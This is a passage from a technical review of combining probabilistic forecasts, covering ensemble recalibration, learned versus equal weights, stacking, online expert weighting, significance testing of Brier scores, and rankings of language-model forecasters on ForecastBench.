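The fitted correction mainly lowered forecasts rather than extremizing them. The typical value of γ for the 26.7% result was 1.16, which moves forecasts only slightly away from one half, while τ halved the odds of every event. Together they changed 0.5 to 0.33 and 0.9 to 0.86. Most of the events did not happen, and the volunteers had overestimated how likely they were. The improvement is therefore good evidence for recalibration, but not for a rule that always pushes forecasts towards 0 or 1.

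### Ensembles of neural networks

The usual way to recalibrate a neural network is temperature scaling, which divides the logarithms of its probabilities by a number called the temperature, exponentiates the results and rescales them to sum to one. With two classes, this divides the log-odds by the temperature, so a temperature below 1 extremizes the forecast and a temperature above 1 pulls it towards one half. Engineers choose the temperature that gives the best score, usually the logarithmic score, on held-out cases.

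Rahaman and Thiery tested the effect of averaging on networks before and after this correction. The table gives results for CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, with Brier scores on the original scale from 0 to 2.

| Forecasts | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks, uncorrected | 70.8% | 9.8% | 0.411 |
| Average of those networks | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.308 |
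| Single networks, each recalibrated | 70.8% | 2.1% | 0.396 |
| Average of the recalibrated networks | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.331 |
| Average of the uncorrected networks, then recalibrated | 78.4% | 3.4% | 0.303 |

The uncorrected networks were overconfident, so averaging them improved their calibration. Averaging the recalibrated networks made their calibration much worse. It still lowered their Brier score from 0.396 to 0.331, but the resulting ensemble was worse than the average of the uncorrected networks. Recalibrating this ensemble lowered its score by only another 0.005.

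The correction made more difference for networks that were underconfident to begin with. Rahaman and Thiery trained such networks on only 1,000 pictures using mixup, a method that blends pairs of training pictures and tends to make networks less confident. Averaging 15 of them lowered the Brier score from 0.464 to 0.432 but raised the calibration error from 7.3% to 13.9%. Recalibrating the average reduced the calibration error to 3.2% and the Brier score to 0.406.

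Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, explain why averaging calibrated networks makes the ensemble underconfident. The ensemble's confidence is the average probability that its members give to the class it chooses. Each member gives that class at most the probability it gives its own first choice, so the ensemble cannot be more confident than its members are on average. If the members are calibrated, their average confidence equals their average accuracy. An ensemble that is more accurate than its members must therefore be underconfident. In the CIFAR-100 test, the recalibrated networks were right about 71% of the time, so the ensemble's average confidence could be at most about 71%, but it was right 78% of the time.

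*Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* reports the same problem in forecasts of El Niño. The ensembles had higher calibration error than almost all of their members, and their Brier scores also suffered at short range. Temperature scaling corrected both problems.

### What the temperature is fitted to

Papers disagree about whether to apply the temperature before or after averaging. Rahaman and Thiery recommend averaging first. *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles* (2020) compared the two orders on CIFAR-100 and found little difference, though applying the temperature first was slightly better in most cases.

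The results are compatible because that comparison chose the temperature that gave the whole ensemble the best score. Rahaman and Thiery also tried a single temperature for all the networks, fitted to the score of the networks' average. It left each network slightly overconfident, which made the average nearly calibrated, and it did about as well as recalibrating after averaging. The mistake is to fit each network's temperature to that network's own score. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) also considers a shared temperature before averaging. With this approach, engineers can still inspect the individual networks, but unlike a temperature applied to the average, it can change which class the ensemble chooses.

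No single temperature, wherever it comes in the sequence, can correct an ensemble that is underconfident on familiar cases and overconfident on unfamiliar ones. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem and uses two numbers instead. The first is a temperature shared by all members, and the second stretches or shrinks the distance between each member's log-odds and the members' average log-odds.

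For example, two members might both forecast 0.75, or one might forecast 0.99 and the other 0.51. The average is 0.75 in both cases, so applying a temperature to it would give both pairs the same result. Doubling the distances on the log-odds scale leaves the first pair unchanged but turns the second into 0.999 and 0.096, which average 0.55, so disagreement makes the combined forecast less confident. In tests on text classification, the method lowered the logarithmic score by up to 15% compared with existing methods, and five members sometimes did better than a temperature-scaled ensemble of up to 50. Heiss and colleagues describe the paper as a preliminary version. They fitted both numbers to the logarithmic score, so the gain in Brier score may differ.

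Two papers from late 2026 found that averaging forecasts can upset their calibration even after they have been corrected. In *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026), combining a calibrated image classifier's forecasts for several altered versions of a picture improved accuracy but could spoil calibration, so the researchers built temperature scaling into the combination. *Leakage-aware calibrated decision-level fusion for mental-health text classification* (2026) fitted a second temperature to the average of recalibrated models. On text from the same source as the training data, the best temperature was below 1, so the average needed extremizing. On text from an outside source, the average was overconfident and the best temperature was above 1, so extremizing would have made the overconfidence worse.

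## Learning weights from past forecasts

Most of the averages in the earlier sections gave every classifier the same weight. Someone with a record of past forecasts and outcomes can use it to give better classifiers more weight. But weights fitted to a short record often do worse than equal weights.

### The weights with the lowest Brier score

Suppose Classifier A has weight w and Classifier B has weight 1 − w. The ambiguity decomposition then becomes

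Brier score = w × (A's score) + (1 − w) × (B's score) − w(1 − w)D

where D is the mean squared gap between their forecasts. The graph of this function against w is a parabola that opens upward, so it has one lowest point. Setting the slope to zero gives

best weight on A = 1/2 + (B's score − A's score)/(2D)

In the six cases, A scored 0.1450, B scored 0.1717 and D is 0.0467, so the best weight on A is 0.786. The weighted average then scores 0.1429, compared with 0.1467 for equal weights and 0.1450 for A alone. (The product rule also scored 0.1429, but that is a coincidence.)

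The formula also shows when a weaker classifier should get any weight. If B's score were worse than A's by D or more, the best weight on A would be at least 1, and the best average would leave B out. The plain average stops beating A alone once the difference reaches D/2. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026) found a similar pattern when language models voted on answers. Balanced weights worked well for models of similar skill, but a pair with a wide gap in skill improved only when one model's weight was between 1/12 and 1/6.

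With more classifiers, the error of the weighted average is the weighted sum of their errors. Squaring it and averaging over the cases gives

Brier score = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼgᵢⱼ

where gᵢⱼ is the mean product of the errors of classifiers i and j, and gᵢᵢ is classifier i's own Brier score. Allen and colleagues proved that finding the best weights is a convex quadratic problem for every kernel score, including the Brier score. Such a problem has no false minima, so standard software can find the best weights quickly and reliably. If two classifiers are copies, any division of weight between them gives the same score.

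The products of errors can matter more than the individual scores. Suppose two classifiers are near-copies. Each has a Brier score of 0.150, and their mean product of errors is 0.145. A third classifier scores 0.170, but its mean product of errors with each of the others is only 0.120. The best weights are 0.32 for each near-copy and 0.35 for the third classifier, even though its score is the worst.

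### Stacking

The score of 0.1429 for A and B is too optimistic because it uses the same six outcomes that determined the weight. A fairer test leaves out one case, finds the best weight between 0 and 1 from the other five, and scores the weighted average on the case left out. Repeating this for all six cases gives weights on A from 0.52 to 1 and a Brier score of 0.170, which is worse than equal weights and only slightly better than B alone.

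Fitted weights can be even more misleading if the classifiers were trained on the same cases used to fit the weights. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, forecasts whatever happened in the most similar case in its training data. For a case it trained on, the most similar case is that case itself, so its forecast is perfect, with a Brier score of 0. Weights fitted to these forecasts would give every other classifier a weight of 0, even if the nearest-neighbour classifier were the worst of them on new cases.

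Stacking, which Wolpert introduced in 1992, prevents this by fitting the weights only to forecasts for cases that the classifiers have not seen:

1. Divide the training cases into several parts, such as five.
2. Train each classifier on four of the parts and record its forecasts for the fifth. Repeat this until every case has a forecast from a model that did not train on it.
3. Fit the combiner to these forecasts and the outcomes.
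4. Train each classifier again on all the training cases, and use the fitted combiner on its forecasts for new cases.

Measuring how well the result performs requires further cases that neither the classifiers nor the combiner have used.

The combiner can be a weighted average or a more flexible model. Logistic regression, for example, can learn weights for the classifiers' log-odds. These weights need not sum to one, so the model can also extremize the combined forecast, moving it closer to 0 or 1.

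A random split is unsuitable when the cases are events over time, because the combiner could learn from later events and then be tested on earlier ones. In their review, Wang and colleagues recommend fitting on earlier periods and testing on the next one, then moving forward and repeating. For language models, the questions should also have been settled after the models' training data ended. Otherwise the combiner may give the most weight to the model that has memorized the most answers.

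### Weights from past accuracy

A simpler approach weights each classifier by its own past performance. Bates and Granger suggested in 1969 that weights could be inversely proportional to past mean squared errors. For A and B, this gives A a weight of only 0.54. The method ignores how the errors are related, but Wang and colleagues cite large comparisons in which it did better than methods that tried to estimate those relationships, because the estimates were too unreliable to be useful.

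Large, Lines and Bagnall tested a method of this kind, called CAWPE, in *A probabilistic classifier ensemble weighting scheme based on cross-validated accuracy estimates*. CAWPE estimates each classifier's accuracy on held-out parts of the training data, raises that estimate to the fourth power, and uses the result as the classifier's weight in an average of the probabilities. The fourth power magnifies differences in accuracy, so a classifier with an accuracy of 0.9 gets 1.6 times the weight of one with 0.8, instead of the 1.125 times it would get if the weights were the accuracies themselves. The researchers chose the exponent "fairly arbitrarily" before running any experiments and did not tune it for the main results.

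They tested CAWPE on 121 public data sets, splitting each into training and test halves in 30 different ways. One version combined five simple classifiers, including logistic regression and a decision tree. Another combined five stronger ones, including a random forest and XGBoost. Both versions were significantly more accurate than any of their members. The table gives average ranks among ten ways of combining the same five classifiers, where 1 is best.

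| | Simple classifiers, errors in labels | Simple classifiers, logarithmic score | Strong classifiers, errors in labels | Strong classifiers, logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAWPE | 4.1 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Majority vote weighted by accuracy | 5.0 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Best of three stacking methods | 4.5 | 5.8 | 5.2 | 6.2 |
| Using only the most accurate classifier | 8.0 | 5.9 | 7.5 | 4.9 |

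Using only the classifier that looked best in training gave more errors than any other method. Stacking produced about as few errors as CAWPE with the simple classifiers but had much worse logarithmic scores. The stacking methods had to learn their combiners from the training data, while CAWPE had to estimate only five accuracies, and many of the data sets were small.

None of the nine rival methods was a plain average of the probabilities, so the table does not show how much the weights contributed. But Large and colleagues also added the method's components one at a time, and report that each helped, including the weights. They did not measure the Brier score. Accuracy is a crude basis for weighting probabilities, since it depends only on the labels.

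### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Equal weights often beat weights learned from past forecasts, even though the best possible weights can never do worse than equal weights, which are one of the options. Stock and Watson named this the "forecast combination puzzle" in 2004. Wang and colleagues trace the finding through decades of economic forecasts and forecasting competitions. In one study of growth and unemployment forecasts, few methods beat the simple average.

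The usual explanation for why equal weights can beat learned ones is that errors in estimating the best weights can worsen the score more than those weights would improve it. With two classifiers, a weight that differs from the best one by δ worsens the score by Dδ², where D is the mean squared difference between their forecasts. If the best weight is 0.6 and D is 0.05, equal weights worsen the score by only 0.0005.

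Suppose now that someone estimates the weight from n independent cases. If S is the Brier score with the best weight, the estimate's expected squared error is roughly S/(nD). Multiplying by D gives

expected cost of estimating one weight ≈ S/n

D cancels out because greater disagreement between the classifiers makes an error in the weight raise the Brier score more, but also makes the weight easier to estimate. If the six cases were typical of A and B, the best weight would lower the average Brier score by 0.0038 compared with equal weights. Estimating the weight from n cases would add about 0.143/n to the score, so a fitted weight would beat equal weights on average only with about 38 cases or more.

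Estimating the weights raises the Brier score, and the increase grows with the number of classifiers. Fifteen classifiers have 14 weights to estimate, since the last one follows from the others. If the best combination scores 0.15, fitting the weights to 100 cases adds about 14 × 0.15/100 = 0.021, which is larger than most of the gains from combining described in earlier sections. With 1,000 cases, the increase falls to about 0.002. Requiring the weights to be non-negative reduces it further, because this rules out many bad estimates.

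The potential gain is often small as well. In the example with the two near-copies, averaging just those two gives a score of 0.1475. Adding the third classifier with equal weights improves the score to 0.1378, but then switching to the best weights improves it by less than 0.0001. Choosing which classifiers to include can therefore matter far more than fine-tuning their weights.

Estimation error may not be the only reason equal weights sometimes outperform estimated ones, because this can happen even with long records. Wang and colleagues cite Zischke and others (2022), who found that in large samples the variation in a combination's performance comes from estimating the forecasting models, not the weights. This is consistent with the formula above, in which the error added by estimating weights disappears as n grows. Another possible reason is that the best weights change over time, since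 a model that did well before a recession may do badly during one.

### When learned weights should win

Learned weights are most likely to beat equal weights when there are many past outcomes, few classifiers, and large, lasting differences in the classifiers' quality or redundancy. Weather forecasting can meet these conditions. Allen and colleagues combined forecasts of wind speed, and their most flexible method was 20–30% more accurate than equal weights and 10–18% more accurate than fitted weights, so fitted weights must have beaten equal weights by roughly 10% or more. These forecasts were of a quantity rather than a class, and they were scored with a relative of the Brier score.

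With a shorter record, a forecaster can move the fitted weights partway towards equality. Wang and colleagues describe a method by Diebold and Shin that drops some forecasts and then moves the weights of the rest towards equality.

Even the best weights cannot correct every kind of error. Suppose a classifier reports 0.2 whenever the true probability is 0.8, and 0.8 whenever it is 0.2. The best a weighted average can do is give this classifier zero weight, but a combiner that learned the pattern could reverse its forecasts and make them useful. Pirš and Štrumbelj (2019), in *Bayesian Combination of Probabilistic Classifiers using Multivariate Normal Mixtures*, distinguish methods that weight sources by performance from methods that model the structure of the sources' errors. They expect weighting to do badly when sources make systematic errors that could be learned, but seldom to do noticeably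 worse than the best source. Methods that model errors can do much better than weighting, but they can also fail badly.

### Updating the weights after every outcome

The methods so far assume that the future will resemble the past. An alternative, which computer scientists call prediction with expert advice, makes no such assumption. *Online prediction of ovarian cancer* (2009) applies this approach with the Brier score and notes that the approach places no restrictions on how the data arise. The outcomes could even come from an opponent trying to make the forecasts fail.

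The forecaster starts with equal weights on K experts, who may be people or models. After each outcome, she multiplies each expert's weight by

e^(−2 × the expert's squared error)

and rescales the weights to sum to one. In the first of the six cases, A's squared error was 0.01 and B's was 0.16. Their weights are therefore multiplied by 0.980 and 0.726, which leaves A with 57% of the total.

She then needs a forecast for the next case. A plain weighted average would work fairly well, but a slightly different formula gives a better guarantee. For each possible outcome y, which is 1 or 0, calculate

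g(y) = −ln Σₖ wₖe^(−2(pₖ − y)²)

and forecast

p = 1/2 + (g(0) − g(1))/4

moving the result to 0 or 1 if it falls outside that range. If all the experts agree, this gives their shared forecast. For the first case, in which A said 0.9 and B said 0.6, it gives 0.728 instead of the average of 0.75.

The formula ensures that, whichever outcome occurs, e^(−2 × her squared error) is at least as large as the weighted average of the same quantity for the experts. Multiplying these inequalities over all the cases shows that

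e^(−2 × her total squared error) ≥ (1/K) × e^(−2 × the best expert's total squared error)

Taking logarithms and dividing by −2 gives

her total squared error ≤ the best expert's total squared error + (ln K)/2

The extra term does not grow with the number of cases. With four experts it is 0.69 in total, so over 1,000 cases her Brier score can exceed the best expert's by at most 0.0007.

*Prediction with expert advice for the Brier game* (Vovk and Zhdanov, 2007) extends this result to any number of classes. It uses Brier's original score, so the extra term is ln K instead of (ln K)/2. It also proves that no method can guarantee a smaller extra term.

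On the six cases, the method has a total squared error of 0.927, compared with 0.87 for A and 1.03 for B. This is 0.057 worse than the better classifier, and the guaranteed maximum is 0.347. A's final weight is 0.58, much closer to equal weighting than the 0.786 that minimises the score on those cases.

Vovk and Zhdanov tested the method on odds from eight bookmakers for 6,473 English football matches, which could end in a home win, a draw or an away win, and from four bookmakers for 10,087 tennis matches. They turned the odds into probabilities by taking one over the payout for each result and rescaling to sum to one. In both sports, the method's total score stayed close to that of the best bookmaker so far, although some bookmakers did poorly and the best one in football kept changing. For the tennis matches, the method's score was fairly close to the worst that its guarantee allowed.

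This guarantee is relative to the best single expert, not the best combination. If A kept its average lead of 0.027 over B, it would have more than 99% of the weight after 100 cases, even though an average with a weight of 0.786 on A would do better. Other sequential methods have guarantees relative to the best fixed weights for a linear pool. Neyman and Roughgarden (2022) explain in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* that, for scores like the Brier score, the total extra loss relative to those weights grows only with the logarithm of the number of cases, so the extra loss per case shrinks towards zero.

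Learning weights for the logarithmic pool is harder, because one expert's forecast near zero can pull the pool's forecast close to zero. If the event then happens, the pool's logarithmic loss can be too large for later cases to offset. Neyman and Roughgarden showed that no method that sets the weights before seeing the forecasts can rule this out on arbitrary data. They obtained a guarantee by assuming that every expert is calibrated, since calibrated experts rarely give tiny probabilities to events that happen. Over T cases, the expected total loss then exceeds that of the best fixed weights by an amount that grows no faster than √T × log T.

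### Two weaker language models against a stronger one

Language models have now made enough forecasts on the same questions to test learned weights on a large scale. Peng and colleagues, whose results for simple averages appeared earlier, also asked whether two weaker models could match a stronger one with weights learned from past data. They sorted the 70 models into 16 overlapping groups, fitted weights on half of the questions in each group and tested them on the other half. They compared the 1,121 pairs with the strongest model in each group and excluded that model from the group's pairs.

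| Rule | Groups in which some pair matched or beat the strongest model | Pairs that did so | Pairs that did at least as well as both members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned average of probabilities | 11 of 16 | 28.1% | 95.7% |
| Learned average of log-odds | 8 of 16 | 7.5% | 91.2% |
| Simple average of probabilities | 8 of 16 | 6.2% | 65.7% |
| Simple average of log-odds | 8 of 16 | 4.6% | 61.5% |

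The learned average of probabilities had a better Brier score than the simple average for 949 of the 1,121 pairs. We would expect this from the formula for fitting error, since fitting two numbers to about 500 questions worsens the Brier score by only about 0.0006 if the questions are independent.

The result for groups is less impressive than it looks, because a group counted as a success if any of its pairs matched the strongest model on the test questions. The largest group had 18 models and up to 136 pairs. Someone choosing a pair beforehand would not know which would succeed, and 72% of pairs failed. The random division may also have made the learned rules look better than they are, because related parts of the same question could fall on both sides of it. For example, one part might ask whether it will rain in both of two cities, and another whether it will rain in only one.

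The learned rules also rescaled the forecasts, because Peng and colleagues required the coefficients to be non-negative but not to sum to one. In one larger test, the best pair was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a coefficient of 0.52 and Mistral Large with 0.14. If both models forecast 0.9, the combined forecast is about 0.59, and it can never exceed 0.66. This pair scored 0.148, compared with 0.177 for the strongest model. Both models had probably overestimated how often the answer would be "yes", and the coefficients corrected for that.

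Rescaling seems to explain much of the improvement. In the five groups where Peng and colleagues saw the clearest gains, the best pair's coefficients summed to between 0.66 and 0.80. The coefficients for the best pairs of newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.1 with GPT-5 Mini, summed to almost exactly one.

Peng and colleagues recalibrated each weaker model separately to check whether rescaling alone was enough. The best recalibrated model matched the strongest model in 7 of the 16 groups but matched the best pair in only 2, so combining models probably helped beyond rescaling. But each group had many more pairs than single models, so the best pair was more likely to have done well by luck. A better comparison would be to multiply the simple average by a single fitted constant, which would separate the effect of rescaling from the effect of unequal weights.

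Larger combinations did not help much. Some combination of three models matched the strongest model in 12 of the 16 groups, and with four or five models the number was 11 again. Only 2 groups had a pair that matched the strongest model at a lower combined price.

More flexible combiners can use information that a weighted average ignores. Peng and colleagues report that Douven also trained logistic regression and a neural network to combine the forecasts in the study of fifteen language models described earlier. Both did better than every individual model and the standard pools, and disagreement among the models was an important source of the gain. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) also describes learned combiners that outperform all their members by using disagreement. For example, a neural network can learn to forecast closer to the base rate when the models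 disagree. But if the answers to Douven's older questions were in some models' training data, a combiner may have learned to give those models more weight, which would not help with future events.

Aitchison and colleagues, who found that Grok 4 was the hardest model to replace, also tried continuous weights on three models at a time. Mixing GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro gained at most 0.6 points over the better of the two on a 100-point scale. Adding a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained for forecasting gained about 2.7 points. The best weights were 0.56 for that model, 0.26 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.18 for GPT-5. All five models in the study scored similarly on their own, so the gains came mainly from differences between their errors. The researchers again chose the weights on the same questions they used for scoring.

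## Ranking classifiers and combinations by Brier score

The table uses two strictly proper scores to rank five sets of forecasts for the six cases: those of Classifier A, those of Classifier B, and the average, logarithmic pool and product of the two.

| Forecast | Brier score | Rank | Logarithmic score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic pool | 0.1393 | 1 | 0.451 | 2 |
| Product rule | 0.1429 | 2 | 0.464 | 3 |
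| Classifier A | 0.1450 | 3 | 0.443 | 1 |
| Average | 0.1467 | 4 | 0.472 | 4 |
| Classifier B | 0.1717 | 5 | 0.527 | 5 |

A ranks third by Brier score but first by logarithmic score because of case 6, where the event did not happen. A gave it a probability of 0.7, and the logarithmic pool gave it 0.753. The pool's squared error on case 6 is 0.078 higher than A's, but its squared errors on the other five cases total 0.112 less, so it has the better Brier score. A has the better logarithmic score because the pool loses 0.196 to A on case 6 and gains only 0.151 on the other five.

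Two strictly proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently, as an earlier example showed. A wrong forecast misleads only users whose thresholds lie between it and the true probability (see the section on decision costs). If the true probability is 0.3, a forecast of 0.6 misleads everyone whom a forecast of 0.4 would mislead, so no proper score gives 0.6 a better expected score. The scores can disagree only if the forecasts err in opposite directions or if each is closer to the truth in some cases.

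Hoessly gives an example of errors in opposite directions. An event has a probability of 0.1, one model predicts 0, and another predicts 0.25. The first has the better expected Brier score, 0.1 against 0.1125, although many people would prefer the second. The second has the better expected logarithmic score, 0.40 against infinity.

Someone who chooses the score after seeing the results can sometimes determine which classifier ranks first. It is best to name one main score beforehand and report at least one other, so that readers can see whether the ranking depends on the score used.

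### Testing a difference on paired cases

A's Brier score is 0.0017 better than the average's. To see whether that could be chance, subtract A's squared error from the average's in each case. The six differences are 0.0525, −0.0700, 0.0225, −0.0975, 0.0300 and 0.0725. Their mean is 0.0017 and their standard deviation is 0.069. The standard error of the mean, which measures how much it would vary between samples of this size, is

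0.069/√6 = 0.028

The difference between A and the average is about a seventeenth of its standard error, so their order is not evidence that either is better. The largest gap in the table, 0.032 between the logarithmic pool and B, is 1.3 standard errors, below the conventional significance threshold of about two.

Pairing the cases matters because some cases are hard for every classifier. Case 6 added a lot to both scores but little to the difference between them. If A and the average had made similar errors on two separate sets of six cases, the standard error of the difference would have been 0.112, four times as large as with pairing. Matching the paired comparison's precision without pairing would take about 16 times as many cases.

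### How many cases are enough

If the paired differences have standard deviation s, a gap of g equals two standard errors when g = 2s/√n. Solving for the number of cases gives

n = (2s/g)²

For a gap of 0.005 and a standard deviation of 0.07, this is (0.14/0.005)² = 784, or about 800 cases. With 800 cases, the observed gap would exceed two standard errors about half the time, because sampling error is as likely to shrink the gap as to enlarge it. Detecting the gap 80% of the time takes about 1,540 cases.

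Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculated that it takes about 350 forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.02 in Brier score between an AI agent and a market price. Detecting half that difference takes four times as many forecasts. Many studies are too small to detect such differences. Hoessly cites a review of clinical prediction models in which a quarter of the samples had 353 patients or fewer.

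It is possible to limit the standard error before any outcome is known. If two forecasts for a case are a and b, their squared errors differ by

(a − y)² − (b − y)² = (a − b)(a + b − 2y)

If two forecasters give an event probabilities a and b, changing the outcome y from 0 to 1 changes the difference between their Brier scores by 2|a − b|. The standard deviation of that difference is therefore 2|a − b|√(q(1 − q)), where q is the true probability, and is never more than |a − b|. For a fixed set of n independent questions, the standard error of the difference in average Brier scores is at most δ/√n, where δ is the root-mean-square gap between the forecasts. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) applies this to two forecasters who typically differ by 0.1 on 100 questions. The standard error is then at most 0.01, so a difference of more than 0.02 would be hard to attribute to luck.

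The same formula explains why good forecasters are hard to rank. Suppose one forecaster reports the true probabilities and another is always off by δ. Their expected scores differ by δ², so if the true probabilities are near one half, it takes about 4/δ² cases for the difference to reach two standard errors. That is again about 800 cases when δ is 0.07, and 10,000 when δ is 0.02.

### Related cases and repeated checks

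These calculations assume that the cases are independent. Forecasts of inflation in ten countries are not, because one oil shock could move all ten. If the cases come in groups of m, and the differences within a group have correlation ρ, the variance of the mean is larger by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

For groups of eight with a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.1, so 800 cases give about as much information as 258 independent ones. One remedy is to average the differences within each group and treat each group as one case. Another is to use the bootstrap on whole groups, drawing many random samples of them with replacement to see how much the result varies.

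For forecasts made in sequence, economists use a test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. It divides the mean difference by a standard error that allows for correlation between nearby dates. If γ₀ is the variance of the differences and γₖ is their covariance k periods apart, the variance of the mean is approximately

(γ₀ + 2γ₁ + 2γ₂ + … )/n

For forecasts h periods ahead, the sum usually stops at γₕ₋₁, because forecasts h or more periods apart do not overlap. If daily forecasts are made two days ahead and the correlation between neighbouring days is 0.3, the variance is 1.6 times as large as for independent cases, so the number of cases needed rises from 784 to about 1,250. The test compares the forecasts as issued, so a classifier that does worse might still do better after training on different data.

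Testing for a significant difference every time a leaderboard updates overnight also raises the false alarm rate. An ordinary test at the 5% level gives a false alarm in 5% of comparisons between equal forecasters, but only when run once, at a planned time. Checking at five evenly spaced points and stopping at the first significant result raises the rate to about 14%, and 20 checks raise it to about 25%.

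Tests that remain valid under continuous monitoring work like a bet. Let d be B's squared error minus A's on the next case. A bettor who suspects that A is better starts with 1 unit of money and chooses a stake λ between 0 and 1 before each outcome. The outcome multiplies the money by 1 + λd. If A is never expected to beat B, the money is not expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. The bettor can therefore check after every case and stop as soon as the money reaches 20. If d has a true mean of 0.005 and a standard deviation of 0.07, reaching 20 typically takes about 1,200 cases with the best stake, which is close to 1.

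### Why scores from different data sets are not comparable

A Brier score depends on how predictable the cases are as well as on how good the forecasts are. In Hoessly's simulations, perfect forecasts had a median score of 0.167 for patients whose risks were spread evenly from 0 to 1, and 0.168 in a population modelled on survey data about smoking. Forecasts that were too high by 0.1 scored better, at 0.064, in a population modelled on osteoporosis, which 7% of people had.

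Even when two populations have the same base rate, worse forecasts can get a better (lower) Brier score. In a population with evenly spread risks and a base rate of one half, forecasts with errors of up to 0.2 scored 0.179. Perfect forecasts scored 0.200 in another population with the same base rate, because more of its patients had risks near one half.

Hoessly lists several related misconceptions. One is that a score of 0 indicates a perfect model. A score of 0 means that every forecast was 0 or 1 and correct, which in medicine more likely indicates overfitting or an error. Another is that a model is useless if it scores about the same as a constant forecast of the base rate. If everyone's risk is similar, even forecasts equal to the true risks can't score much better than the constant, and by chance they can score worse. In a simulation with risks between 0 and 0.2, they scored worse in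 6% of samples of 300 patients.

### Skill scores

The skill score, 1 − B/R, corrects for part of this by comparing a Brier score B with the score R of a reference forecast. A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, the reference has 0, and anything worse than the reference is negative. With the base rate as the reference, R is 0.2222 in the six cases, so the logarithmic pool has a skill of 0.37, classifier A has 0.35 and classifier B has 0.23. Baggio and Muzy (2026), in *Forecasting rare exceedance events*, also write the base-rate version in Murphy's terms, as (discrimination − miscalibration) / uncertainty.

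Laurence Wilson works through two data sets in *Verification of probability and ensemble forecasts*, training material for weather forecasters. Forecasts for one weather station had a Brier score of 0.085, and constant forecasts of the base rate would have scored 0.094, so the skill score is 0.10. In the other data set, Canadian forecasts scored 0.224 against 0.241 for the base rate, a skill of 0.07. The station forecasts have a much better Brier score than the Canadian ones, but the difference in skill is small. European forecasts in the second data set scored 0.244, a skill of −0.01.

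Skill scores from different data sets are not fully comparable, because they adjust for the base rate but not for how widely the individual risks vary. In Hoessly's simulations, forecasts that equal the true risks have a skill of about 0.33 when the risks are spread evenly and about 0.09 when they cluster around one half.

Pooling places with different climates can also create apparent skill. Suppose it rains on 10% of days at one station and 50% at another. Forecasting each station's own base rate every day scores 0.17, while forecasting the overall rate of 30% scores 0.21. The station base rates therefore have a skill of 0.19 relative to the overall rate, even though they use no information about the day's weather. Wilson warns about the effect of the underlying climate on skill scores in general. In the same material, skill rises from 0.10 for one station to 0.19 for twenty, and differences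 between the stations may explain some of that increase.

A skill score does not change the ranking of forecasters who answered the same cases, because it divides all their scores by the same number. Its main use is to show how large an improvement is.

### When entrants answer different questions

Forecasters on a live benchmark rarely all answer the same questions, because new models arrive after old questions have closed. *An IRT forecasting model* points out that a forecaster's mean Brier score then depends on which events they chose. In a test of seven language models, *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) attributed 85.2% of the variation in Brier scores to the questions and 0.5% to the models.

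The cleanest solution is to compare forecasters only on questions they all answered, as Peng and colleagues did with pairs of weaker models. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) instead subtracts each question's average score across all systems. But that average depends on which systems answered, so a question that only strong systems answered will look easy.

ForecastBench, the benchmark for AI forecasting mentioned earlier, estimates how hard each question was. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula for a single question:

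adjusted score = Brier score − question's difficulty + average difficulty

ForecastBench takes half its questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms and generates the other half from data such as share prices. A market question's difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts are due. For data questions, a statistical model fits one number to each forecaster and one to each question, so that the sum of the two is as close as possible to the forecaster's actual score on that question.

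For example, suppose X and Y both answer one question, on which X scores 0.20 and Y scores 0.22. X also scores 0.04 on an easy question that only X answered, and Y scores 0.30 on a hard question that only Y answered. Their raw averages are 0.12 and 0.26, but the model estimates that Y is only 0.02 worse, because the two can be compared only on the shared question.

Forecasters who share no questions can also be compared through a chain of other forecasters. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger note that GPT-4.5 shared no questions with the superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records who answered questions in July 2024. The comparison between the two depends entirely on models that shared questions with both. New models must wait 50 days before joining the main leaderboard, so that enough of their questions have resolved.

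In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous Dominus (2026) reports that in a simulation by the benchmark's operators, the adjusted scores produced a ranking that had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for the raw Brier score. But the adjustment assumes that a harder question raises everyone's score equally. Dominus found that when the market's squared error on a question was higher by 0.10, the average forecaster's was higher by only about 0.067. Subtracting the full 0.10 therefore favours forecasters who had harder questions. In this case, however, the superforecasters' mix of questions made almost no difference to their score.

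Organisers can also bias a comparison by choosing questions according to how uncertain their outcomes are. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) uses simulated worlds in which the researchers know each event's probability, and measures how much each Brier score exceeds the one that forecasting this probability would earn. On 750 questions chosen to have middling probabilities, the excess averaged 0.141 for 24 models but was only 0.075 for a constant forecast of 0.5. The selection helps the constant forecast, which can't be far wrong when no probability is near 0 or 1. Reweighting the questions to correct for part of the selection raised the constant forecast's excess to 0.096, although the ranking of the models hardly changed. Choosing questions by topic or time horizon, which forecasters know in advance, does not have this effect.

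### The standings in 2026

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best was an ensemble from the company Cassi AI. The p-values for a difference in accuracy were 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind, all well above the usual 0.05 threshold. The institute said the results fitted parity better than an AI lead, and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

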